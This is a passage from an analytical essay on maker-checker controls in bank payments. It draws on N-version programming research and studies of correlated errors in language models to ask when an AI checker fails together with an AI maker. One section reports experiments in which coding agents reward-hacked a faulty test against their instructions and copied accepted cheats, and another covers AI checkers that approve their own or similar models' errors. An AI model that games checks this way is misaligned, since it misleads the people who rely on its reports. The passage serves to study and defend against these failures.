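In other words, the checker is no more likely to miss an error on the orders the maker gets wrong than on any others. If the left side is larger, the errors are correlated, and more wrong orders get through than expected from the separate error rates.

Organisational separation does not produce this kind of independence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, recall that early advocates of using several versions of a program mainly used "independent" to mean that the programming teams did not talk to each other. These advocates seem to have assumed that statistical independence would follow. But in banking, the three people who handled the Revlon payment worked for two companies and still made the same mistake. Conversely, two colleagues at neighbouring desks may make unrelated typing mistakes.

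A payment system can enforce separate logins, but it has no way to enforce different mistakes.

### A common cause in 100,000 orders

Suppose the maker prepares 100,000 orders a year and gets 1 percent of them, or 1,000, wrong. If the checker's errors are unrelated to the maker's and it misses 5 percent of these wrong orders, 50 go out.

Now suppose that 30 percent of the maker's errors have a cause that always misleads the checker too. For example, the bank's document store may hold a loan contract but not the later amendment that raised the margin. The maker calculates the interest with the old margin, and the checker uses the same contract and gets the same figure. All 300 of these orders pass, along with 5 percent of the other 700, for a total of 335.

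| Share of errors with a common cause | Passed because of the common cause | Passed from the rest | Total passed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 | 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 145 | 14.5% |
| 30% | 300 | 35 | 335 | 33.5% |

If c is the share of errors with a common cause and m is the miss rate on the remaining errors, the overall miss rate is c + (1 − c)m. When c is large, a more careful checker makes little difference. Cutting m from 5 percent to 1 percent only reduces the 335 wrong orders to 307. Adding another checker who uses the same document store would leave about 302, even if that checker's other mistakes were independent. Putting the missing amendment into the store would leave only 35, because the maker would then get those 300 orders right.

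The check is still worth having at a common cause of 30 percent, since it stops 665 of the 1,000 wrong orders. The calculation assumes that the common cause always misleads the checker. If it did so only half the time, and the checker caught the rest of those errors, 185 wrong orders would pass instead of 335.

Shared errors may come from the documents, as with the missing amendment or a forged notice. They may come from the bank's instructions, for instance if the manual tells everyone to use a 360-day year and one contract specifies 365. Or the maker and checker may have learned the same wrong convention from the same textbook or training data. Replacing the checker may remove this last cause, but the new checker will still miss the amendment unless it checks another source.

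### Why separate work fails together

The example divides errors into those the checker always misses and those it misses at its usual rate. In practice, some orders are harder than others, and this alone is enough to make errors correlated. Software engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer compares the results. The method was appealing because two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases would both fail only once in a million if their failures were independent.

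Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this is too optimistic. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult x is. If two programs come from this population at random, without any contact between their authors, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

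P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the result we would expect if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it cannot be negative. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input is hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

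Suppose 90 percent of a bank's orders are plain and nobody gets them wrong. The other 10 percent depend on an unusual clause, which each employee has a 10 percent chance of misreading. Each employee is then wrong on 1 percent of all orders. If their errors were independent across all orders, two employees would both be wrong on 1 order in 10,000. But all their errors fall on the unusual orders, where both are wrong 1 time in 100, so they are both wrong on 1 in 1,000 of all orders, ten times as many. This rate is the square of the mean error probability (0.0001) plus the variance of that probability across orders (0.0009). It occurs without collusion or copying, and even though one employee's mistake on a particular order has no influence on the other's.

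Eckhardt and Lee also warned against treating a low error rate as a sign of independence. Two systems that are each right 99.9 percent of the time may still be wrong on the same few orders. A bank that knows only the accuracy of its maker and its checker cannot calculate how many wrong payments will get past both.

Their formula covers two programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

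P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It is negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, so the two fail together less often than independence predicts.

The maker in the table below is the employee just described, who makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 orders, all on orders with an unusual clause. Each of the three checkers would miss 5 percent of wrong orders if errors were spread evenly over all orders.

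| Checker | Misses on unusual orders | Misses on plain orders | Covariance | Maker's wrong orders passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the maker is weak | 50% | 0% | 0.0045 | 500 |
| Equally good everywhere | 5% | 5% | 0 | 50 |
| Strong where the maker is weak | 0% | 5.6% | −0.0005 | 0 |

The three checkers would look the same on a general test, but for this maker, one is nearly useless and another is perfect.

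Banks should not count on a negative correlation between the maker's errors and the checker's. According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from separately written programs and a negative one in a rather contrived experiment with seeded errors. The reviewers saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. A lack of correlation is not enough either. A checker that misses 40 percent of errors of every kind has no correlation with the maker, but it still lets through 400 of the 1,000 wrong orders.

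The same theory applies to repeated checks. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000) that applying one error-finding procedure twice helps less than it would if the two passes were independent, because an error that escaped once is probably hard for that procedure to find. If a checker misses 5 percent of errors, a bank that runs it twice should therefore expect to miss more than 0.25 percent. Using a different procedure for the second check may do better, provided it is good at finding the errors that the first one misses.

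### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their output with that of a reference program.

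Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. The difference between 127 and 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance.

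The preliminary analysis found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, so copying between classmates is unlikely to explain them. Some of the mistakes were easy to understand. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The specification was not at fault, and the authors attributed the mistake to a lack of understanding of geometry.

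Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it measured a casual classroom process rather than their method, which had strict rules for development and communication. They also considered the acceptance tests inadequate and the program too small to allow much diversity. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

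In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as its advocates had published it, and that their programs were more reliable than those in the Los Angeles experiments that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input due to different faults. The Los Angeles study had not tested whether failures coincided more often than expected by chance. A later NASA-led study, run by a group that included one of the critics, did test this. It used 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics preferred, and it also rejected independence.

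That confirmation largely settles the dispute over independence, but another objection matters more for a bank than for missile defence. Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same case, even if their wrong answers differed. One critic argued that the system goes wrong only when the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed. This is true of a missile interceptor, but a bank can usually delay a payment. If the correct figure is $1,875,000 and the maker calculates $1,800,000 while the checker calculates $1,790,000, the mismatch stops the order. Counts of joint failures can therefore overstate the danger for payments, at least where the checker calculates its own figure.

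Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and did not claim that multiple versions are useless. In their data, groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than the best single programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) and got a similar result. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected, but majority voting still cut the average number of failures by two thirds.

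### Running a seeded-error test

Since a bank cannot assume independence, it has to measure how often the checker approves wrong orders. In a seeded-error test, the bank takes orders whose correct version it knows, alters them, and mixes them with correct orders in the checker's queue. An altered order might use a margin of 2 percentage points where the contract requires 2.25, or send the money to an account the pension fund has closed. The bank should run the test on a copy of the payment system that cannot send money. Nothing should reveal which orders are altered or when the test is running, because employees who know they are being tested will read more carefully.

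The miss rate is the share of wrong orders that the checker approves. The bank should also count the correct orders it rejects, since a checker that rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero.

A checker can catch every seeded error in a test and still have a true miss rate above zero. If it misses 1 percent of errors, the chance that it catches all of 300 seeded errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. With a higher miss rate, the chance is smaller. If the checker catches all 300, the bank can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is no more than about 1 percent. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of seeded errors.

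| Seeded errors, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. For a bank to have 99 percent confidence in a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the checker must catch about 4,600 errors without a miss. Littlewood and colleagues give this figure for safety systems in general in their 2001 review. Software can check that many orders overnight, but an employee spending ten minutes on each would need about 770 hours, so banks will usually know the miss rate of their human checkers much less precisely.

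These bounds hold only if the seeded errors are a random sample of the errors that matter. Three hundred orders with the same wrong margin from the same contract are close to one test repeated 300 times. The bounds also concern averages, so they offer little protection against a dishonest maker who has learned which false orders the checker approves.

Testing is also limited at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures when the required reliability is extremely high. A bank might want the chance of sending out $120 million by mistake to be one in a billion, but no practical number of seeded errors could confirm that rate. Multiplying the error rates of maker and checker would produce a very low figure, but only by assuming that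 their failures are independent, which is the assumption in doubt.

### Why the seeds must include the maker's own mistakes

In the example where 30 percent of errors share a common cause, suppose the testers invent all the seeded errors by swapping digits, changing currencies and entering random account numbers. None of these errors involves the missing amendment, so the test finds a miss rate of about 5 percent. The bank therefore expects 50 wrong payments a year but gets 335. A larger test of the same kind would not correct the estimate, though it would make the bank more confident in it.

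In the terms Littlewood and colleagues used in 2000, a checker has a separate chance of missing each kind of error, and its overall miss rate is the average of those chances, weighted by how common each kind is. If the seeded errors are a different mix from the maker's, the test calculates the wrong average.

More imaginative testing may not solve the problem, because testers can share the blind spot. Knight and Leveson suggested that people who write tests are also likely to make the mistakes that programmers commonly make. Someone at Citigroup who believed that one field was enough to keep Revlon's principal inside the bank would probably not have seeded an order with only one field filled in as a test error, because they would have thought the order was correct.

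A small sample of the maker's real mistakes can reveal a large common cause. If 30 percent of the maker's errors come from a common cause, a random sample of nine errors has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 10 percent do, the bank needs a sample of 29 for a 95 percent chance. Samples this small cannot measure the miss rate accurately, but they would show the bank that its 5 percent figure is wrong.

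To collect the errors, the bank needs more than the list of orders that checkers have rejected, which contains only errors that somebody caught. Errors with a common cause are missing from it because they got through. The bank also needs to look at payments it has already made, using customers' complaints, later corrections and a random sample that staff recalculate from the original sources. To find the missing amendment, staff would have to ask the borrower or the pension fund for the full contract instead of opening the bank's own document store.

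If the maker is an AI agent, the bank can run it on old orders and compare the results with amounts the bank has verified. The amounts need verifying because an old payment that everyone accepted may contain the same mistake. At an error rate of 1 percent, about 30,000 old orders would yield 300 genuine errors. The bank can then give the checker these errors exactly as the maker produced them, including any explanation the maker attached, since a persuasive explanation may help mislead the checker.

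The bank can also have maker and checker work separately on the same old orders and count how often both are wrong. Suppose that in 10,000 orders the maker gets 100 wrong and the checker 500. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 100 × 500 / 10,000, or 5 orders. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used this calculation for programs written by language models and found far more overlap than independent errors would produce. If the bank finds 40 orders that both got wrong, it should read them, because they are the best clue to the common cause. This comparison doesn't replace the seeded-error test, because in real use the checker may see the maker's figure first and be misled by it.

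### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the checker that was tested. For conventional software, the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues describes a conservative rule, which is to treat the program as new after any change and count only the failure-free operation since then. Even a correction can introduce a new fault, and nobody can put a limit in advance on how much harm that fault may do. The case for this rule is at least as strong for a language model, because an update can change its answers on orders unrelated to the reason for the update.

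An update can make a checker better at catching ordinary errors but worse as a second check on the maker. Suppose the maker produces 1,000 wrong orders, and 10 percent of them come from a cause the checker shares. The checker misses all of those and 5 percent of the rest, so 145 wrong orders pass. A new version misses only 2 percent of ordinary errors but misreads a type of margin clause in the same way as the maker. If this raises the shared portion to 30 percent, 314 wrong orders pass. A test with invented errors would show an improvement, even though more than twice as many wrong orders now pass.

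The bank also needs a new test when the maker is updated, even if the checker has not changed. The new maker may no longer make the mistakes in the bank's collection and may make others that the checker has never encountered, so the bank has to collect new errors before it can measure the miss rate again. The same applies after a change to either party's instructions or to the documents they use.

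A vendor may change a model without the bank noticing, so the bank should also run small tests between updates. If the miss rate has risen to 5 percent, a weekly batch of 60 seeded errors has about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one miss. The batches should contain recent errors by the maker that nobody has used to adjust the checker. If the vendor has already corrected the checker on the orders in a batch, a clean result may show only that the checker now handles those orders.

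## When maker and checker run on the same model

Shared errors seem most likely when maker and checker run on the same foundation model, because both would have learned to read loan contracts from the same training data. Giving them separate logins and instructions would not change that. A bank might still choose this arrangement because it would need only one supplier contract and one security review.

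### How the two agents can fail together

The model may have learned a mistake. By convention, a bank counts the first day of an interest period but not the last. If the model counts both, the maker gets 91 days instead of 90 and orders an interest payment of $1,820,000 instead of $1,800,000. The checker repeats the calculation from the original documents, as a careful checker should, and also gets $1,820,000.

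Running the checker several times does little to catch this kind of mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put science and trivia questions to Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes and looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many that never varied. A method that looks for disagreement between attempts detected these constant errors about as well as guessing. The constant errors seemed largely specific to the model, since only 9.6 percent of one model's recurred consistently in the one other model it was compared with.

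An ambiguous document can have the same effect. Suppose the company owes $420 million, holds $30 million in cash and earns $100 million a year. Its total debt is 4.2 times earnings, above the contract's threshold of four, but its debt after subtracting cash is only 3.9 times earnings. The parties meant total debt, but the margin clause does not specify this. If the model tends to subtract cash, because that is how many other contracts measure debt, both agents apply the lower margin, the fund receives $75,000 too little, and rechecking the calculation does not reveal the error.

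The checker may also favour text that resembles its own. For example, if the maker attaches a short explanation of why the 2-point margin applies, the checker may rate it as sound because it would have written nearly the same explanation.

The checker may also rely on the maker's summary. If the maker wrongly writes that it has compared the debt with the threshold, the checker may confirm only that $120 million at 6 percent for 90 days comes to $1.8 million, so neither agent has checked the margin. One deceptive document can also mislead both agents.

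The two agents can also fail together because they depend on the same supplier. If the supplier has an outage on the due date, both agents stop and the interest is paid late, though no wrong payment goes out. Using two suppliers would not necessarily reduce such delays, because a payment needs both agents and an outage at either supplier would stop it. But if only one supplier were down, the bank would have to find an employee for only one of the two roles.

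A model update is more dangerous than an outage because it can go unnoticed. If only the maker changes and starts to subtract cash from debt, the checker will probably reject more orders, and the bank will investigate. If both change on the same day, they continue to agree. A bank that can choose its model versions could keep the checker on the old version for a few weeks after updating the maker.

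### Early findings on self-preference and self-correction

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above other text of the same quality. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then asked each model to pick the better summary from pairs containing one of its own and one by a person or another model. When two models judged each other's work, their combined preference for their own summaries was higher than impartial judges could produce. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others 73.5 percent of the time, and training a model to get better at recognising its own text strengthened its preference for that text.

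Choosing the better of two summaries differs greatly from checking an amount, which is right or wrong however well the maker explains it. Some self-preference is also justified, because a good model often does write the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated this from harmful self-preference, in which a model prefers its own answer although it is worse. Harmful self-preference was most pronounced on questions the judging model got wrong. This is a concern for a four-eyes control, which is meant to catch the maker's errors. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful preference.

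Newer models may show less of this bias, at least on some tasks. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, had several leading models judge replies, including their own. It found no strong pattern of models judging their own model family more leniently.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of whether models can find and fix their own mistakes. The models solved school mathematics problems, reviewed their solutions and answered again. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-4 was right on 95.5 percent at first, 91.5 percent after one review and 89.0 percent after two. The researchers also tried three wordings of the review instruction on GPT-4 Turbo, including a neutral one stating that the answer might be correct or incorrect. None raised its score above the 91.5 percent it had achieved before review.

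A checker would do less damage than these figures suggest, because it cannot rewrite an order. Where GPT-4 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, a checker would have rejected a correct payment, and an employee would have had to resolve it. It matters more for a bank that the models were bad at judging whether their own reasoning was correct.

### When the error appears to be someone else's

A model might fail to correct its own error because it cannot recognise the error, or because it does not look for errors in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. The errors ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics.

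The test covered 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Tsui's blind spot measure is the share of corrections that a model makes in the user's text but fails to make in its own. If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message and only 28 in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The average across the models was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that average by 89.3 percent. Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none.

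Earlier work may have underestimated models' ability to correct their own errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that a range of open models often corrected them without help.

Giving the checker the order in a fresh session, meaning a new conversation that contains nothing from the maker's, may not be enough to remove the blind spot. Tsui's result suggests that this would help a bank with one model, because the checker would see the maker's error as someone else's. But most of the errors in the test were planted, and many were easy. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them.

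At that rate, a checker in a fresh session would stop between 43 and 108 of the maker's 1,000 wrong orders. That is probably too pessimistic for a current model checking interest payments. In Tsui's illustration, the user's message contains the wrong answer but does not ask for a review, whereas a bank would tell its checker to look for mistakes. Still, the gap between planted and natural errors is what one would expect if a model often lacks the knowledge to see what it did wrong, knowledge it would still lack if the error appeared to come from someone else.

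*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to approval. Models wrote a software fix and rated whether it would work, either in the same reply, in a follow-up turn, or in a fresh conversation. In a fresh conversation, they rated a working fix above a failing one about 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent in a follow-up turn and 89 percent in the same reply, mainly because the models overrated code that did not work. Allowing more reasoning did not reliably help.

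Telling the models who had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias depended mainly on whether the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn. The bank therefore gains much more from opening a new conversation for the checker than from telling it that a different agent prepared the order. The bias was also much weaker on code from other sources. A checker that shares a conversation with the maker could therefore do well on a seeded-error test that uses errors written by employees, and the bank would discover its leniency only in real use.

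### Whether a fresh session, a different role and a sceptical instruction are enough

A vendor could reasonably reply that nobody should run maker and checker in one conversation. The vendor would start its checker in a new conversation, give it the role of a payments controller and tell it to assume that the order may be wrong. Several experiments have tested such arrangements.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine types of task by giving them a problem and a finished answer and asking whether the answer was correct. The paper measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right before the check. If a maker prepares 99 percent of orders correctly and 99.5 percent of the approved orders are correct, the gain is half a percentage point. Models gained least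 from checking their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers but somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models.

The researchers suggest that strong models already check themselves while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the answers from one recent model family, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from two older ones. If the maker has already looked for its own mistakes, those left in the order are ones this model does not find, so a second check by the same model catches less. Mathematics and logic puzzles were also easier to check than factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A same-model checker may therefore be quite good at finding a wrong multiplication in the interest payment but poor at finding a wrong rule for counting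 days.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the vendor. The researchers had models write programs for 116 difficult tasks, then told the same model to act as an expert code reviewer and find bugs in each draft. GPT-5.5 solved 83 tasks at first and 98 after reviewing its own work. It repaired 21 of its 33 failures but broke 6 working programs. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 106 tasks both before and after review, because it repaired 3 of its 10 failures and broke 3 working programs.

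If the reviewers had only been able to reject, they would have stopped at least 21 of 33 bad programs in one case and 3 of 10 in the Opus case. Ten failures are too few for a firm conclusion about Opus, but the difference fits the idea that self-review adds less when the maker is already good, and a bank would presumably choose a good maker.

The benefit of the fresh session itself is uncertain. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested it with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors, and reported that reviewers who saw only the finished text did better than those who kept the conversation that had produced it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), an October reanalysis of the data by the same author, scores reviewers on both how many errors they found and how many of their findings were real. Fresh sessions scored 28.6 percent and the original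 session 27.1 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. A single fresh review found at most 56 of the 150 planted errors, and two together found 64.

These figures should be read with some caution because Song excluded one set of reviews of doubtful origin, no raw output survives for the other same-model reviews, and the two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request. The result does not contradict the larger effect that Khullar and colleagues found, since listing the errors in a document is a different task from rating one's own code. But it suggests that a bank should not expect much from a fresh session alone.

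A fresh session does not guarantee a competent reviewer either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to judge finished changes to real software without knowing who had written them. The models were right 53 percent of the time. An interest payment is much simpler than a change to a large program, so that figure does not apply to payment checks. The experiments also found that coding agents reported work as complete once it passed tests they had written themselves, even when those tests missed a mistake. In a bank, a maker's note that all its checks have passed would be weak evidence for the same reason.

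The bank can also undo the benefit of a fresh session by passing that note along. Song describes an earlier pilot in which one agent did the work, another verified it and a third directed them. The later agents could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them.

| Route to shared failure | Effect of a fresh session | Effect of a different role or sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap in knowledge | Stays open | Stays open, unless the instruction supplies the missing rule |
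| Same reading of an ambiguous clause | Stays open | May narrow if the checker must list other readings and refer doubtful cases to an employee |
| Preference for its own text | Largely closes for text from the same conversation, less surely for text that merely resembles its own | Naming another author has little effect |
| Reliance on the maker's summary | Closes only if the bank withholds the summary | May narrow if the checker must calculate the amount before it sees the maker's |
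| Outage or update at the supplier | Stays open | Stays open |

An instruction can close a gap in knowledge if somebody has noticed the gap. Once an employee finds the 91-day mistake, the bank can tell both agents how to count the days. A general instruction to be sceptical is less useful and can lead the checker to reject correct orders. Every case in Tsui's main test contained an error, so a prompt to reconsider could only help, whereas most of the answers that Huang and colleagues had models review were already right. Suppose a sceptical instruction makes the checker reject 5 percent of correct orders. A bank with 100,000 orders a year, 1,000 of them wrong, would then have 4,950 false alarms. The employees who handle the rejections would soon learn that most of them are mistaken.

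### Cheating that spreads after a rejection

The maker discussed so far makes honest mistakes, but an AI maker may also break a rule to pass a check, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this behaviour passes between agents, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and report a task they could not complete.

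Seven percent of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 percent of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated too. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68 percent still copied it, compared with 96 percent without the note.

One experiment resembles a four-eyes control with a single model. An AI reviewer read each program and accepted or rejected it, and then another agent running on the same model saw the program and the verdict. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheating programs, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those programs and verdicts also cheated.

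The reviewer's record is encouraging for same-model checking, but it is not evidence that the reviewer would notice the wrong margin. The reviewer caught code written to fool a test, which openly breaks a stated rule, and catching it required no knowledge that the cheating agent lacked.

In a bank, the equivalent might be a payment form that requires a reference number the pension fund no longer issues. One maker agent enters last quarter's number to get past the form. The AI checker rejects the order, so no money moves, but the order stays in a shared history that other maker agents consult, and some of them try the same thing. If the checker misses 1 such order in 172, 59 further attempts have about a 29 percent chance of getting at least one through. If one did get through, the history would contain an approved example, which in Vaid's experiments spread far more readily than a rejected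 one.

It is hard to estimate how often this would happen with payments. Vaid used only programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly, while nearly all payment orders have a correct version that the system will accept. Most of the experiments also began with a cheat that Vaid planted. The choice of model mattered a great deal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

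Fresh sessions help more against copied cheating than against gaps in knowledge. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. A bank could therefore start a new session for every order and hide rejected orders from the makers, although Vaid has not tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops the copying. Warnings also work better before the system has accepted a cheat. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no verdict, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted it.

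## When the checker is a different model, a fixed rule or a person

Starting a fresh session doesn't fill a gap in a model's knowledge, so a bank might buy its maker and its checker from different companies. Model diversity helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and coming from different companies is weak evidence that they do.

### How often different models share a wrong answer

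Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards that record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
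|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on the first leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on the second.

A shared supplier explains only part of this. On the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures had a matching rate of about 0.40. Sharing a company added about 0.07, and sharing a base architecture added about 0.08. The rate was also about 0.05 higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 0.14, while a shared company added only 0.02. If a bank picks the best model from each of two companies, the models' high accuracy may therefore raise the matching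 rate by more than using different companies lowers it.

The pattern also appears outside multiple choice. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared some of the scores with human ratings. Errors by models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was not clearly different for models from the same company. But how well a résumé fits a job is partly a matter of taste, so some of these shared errors may be disagreements with the human raters.

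### From a shared answer to a wrong payment

If the checker calculates its own figure and the payment system compares it with the maker's, an error passes only if the checker is also wrong and also agrees:

P(error passes) = P(checker wrong, given maker wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

Suppose the maker gets 1,000 orders wrong. The checker also gets half of them wrong, and in 60 percent of those cases it gives the same wrong figure as the maker, so 300 wrong orders pass. The system holds the other 700 because the two figures differ. The checker's figure is right for 500 of these and wrong for 200. An employee who settles mismatches by accepting the checker's figure would replace one mistake with another in those 200 cases.

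The second factor helps only if the checker calculates its own figure before it sees the maker's. If it sees the maker's figure first, in the worst case it passes all 500 of the orders it would have got wrong.

When two models both get a payment wrong, they could give the same wrong answer more or less often than the 60 percent found on the leaderboards. A test question has three wrong options, whereas an interest payment has millions of possible wrong amounts, so two random slips will almost never match. But mistakes in reading a contract are rarely random. If the only doubt is whether the margin is 2 or 2.25 percentage points, two models that both choose wrongly will always agree. Examiners also write wrong options to look attractive, and exam questions mostly test what a model remembers, while the bank's checker has the contract in front of it. The leaderboards also provide no estimate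 of the first factor for loan contracts.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was larger for models from the judge's own company or with the same architecture. Judges also understated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves, so a bank whose maker is stronger than its checker should expect the checker to reject some correct orders.

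### Why better models may be less diverse

Before these larger comparisons, Bradley (2024) found the same pattern in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, which compared 37 models on a difficult multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions. Even the least similar pair shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, by about three standard deviations, and the median pair was 13 standard deviations above chance. Models from the same family were not always similar, as one version of Meta's Llama 3 differed markedly from all the other models, including its closest relatives.

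Bradley also found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of them, either the official answer was wrong or several options were right. A bank's own records could also be wrong. If two unrelated models both calculate $1,875,000 and the loan system shows $1,800,000, somebody should check whether the loan system has the old margin before assuming the models are wrong.

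Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more refined measure of similarity. It builds on an older one:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so the expected agreement is 82 percent. If two models with that accuracy are both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The new measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

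Goel and colleagues used this measure to test something close to an AI checker. Nine models marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model approved 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although in the multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model had been right on 41 percent of questions and the Llama model on 51 percent.

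The paper's other main finding is that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, although the comparison covered only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The effect seemed stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind a bank would use. But these are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving the cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

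### Evidence from newer models

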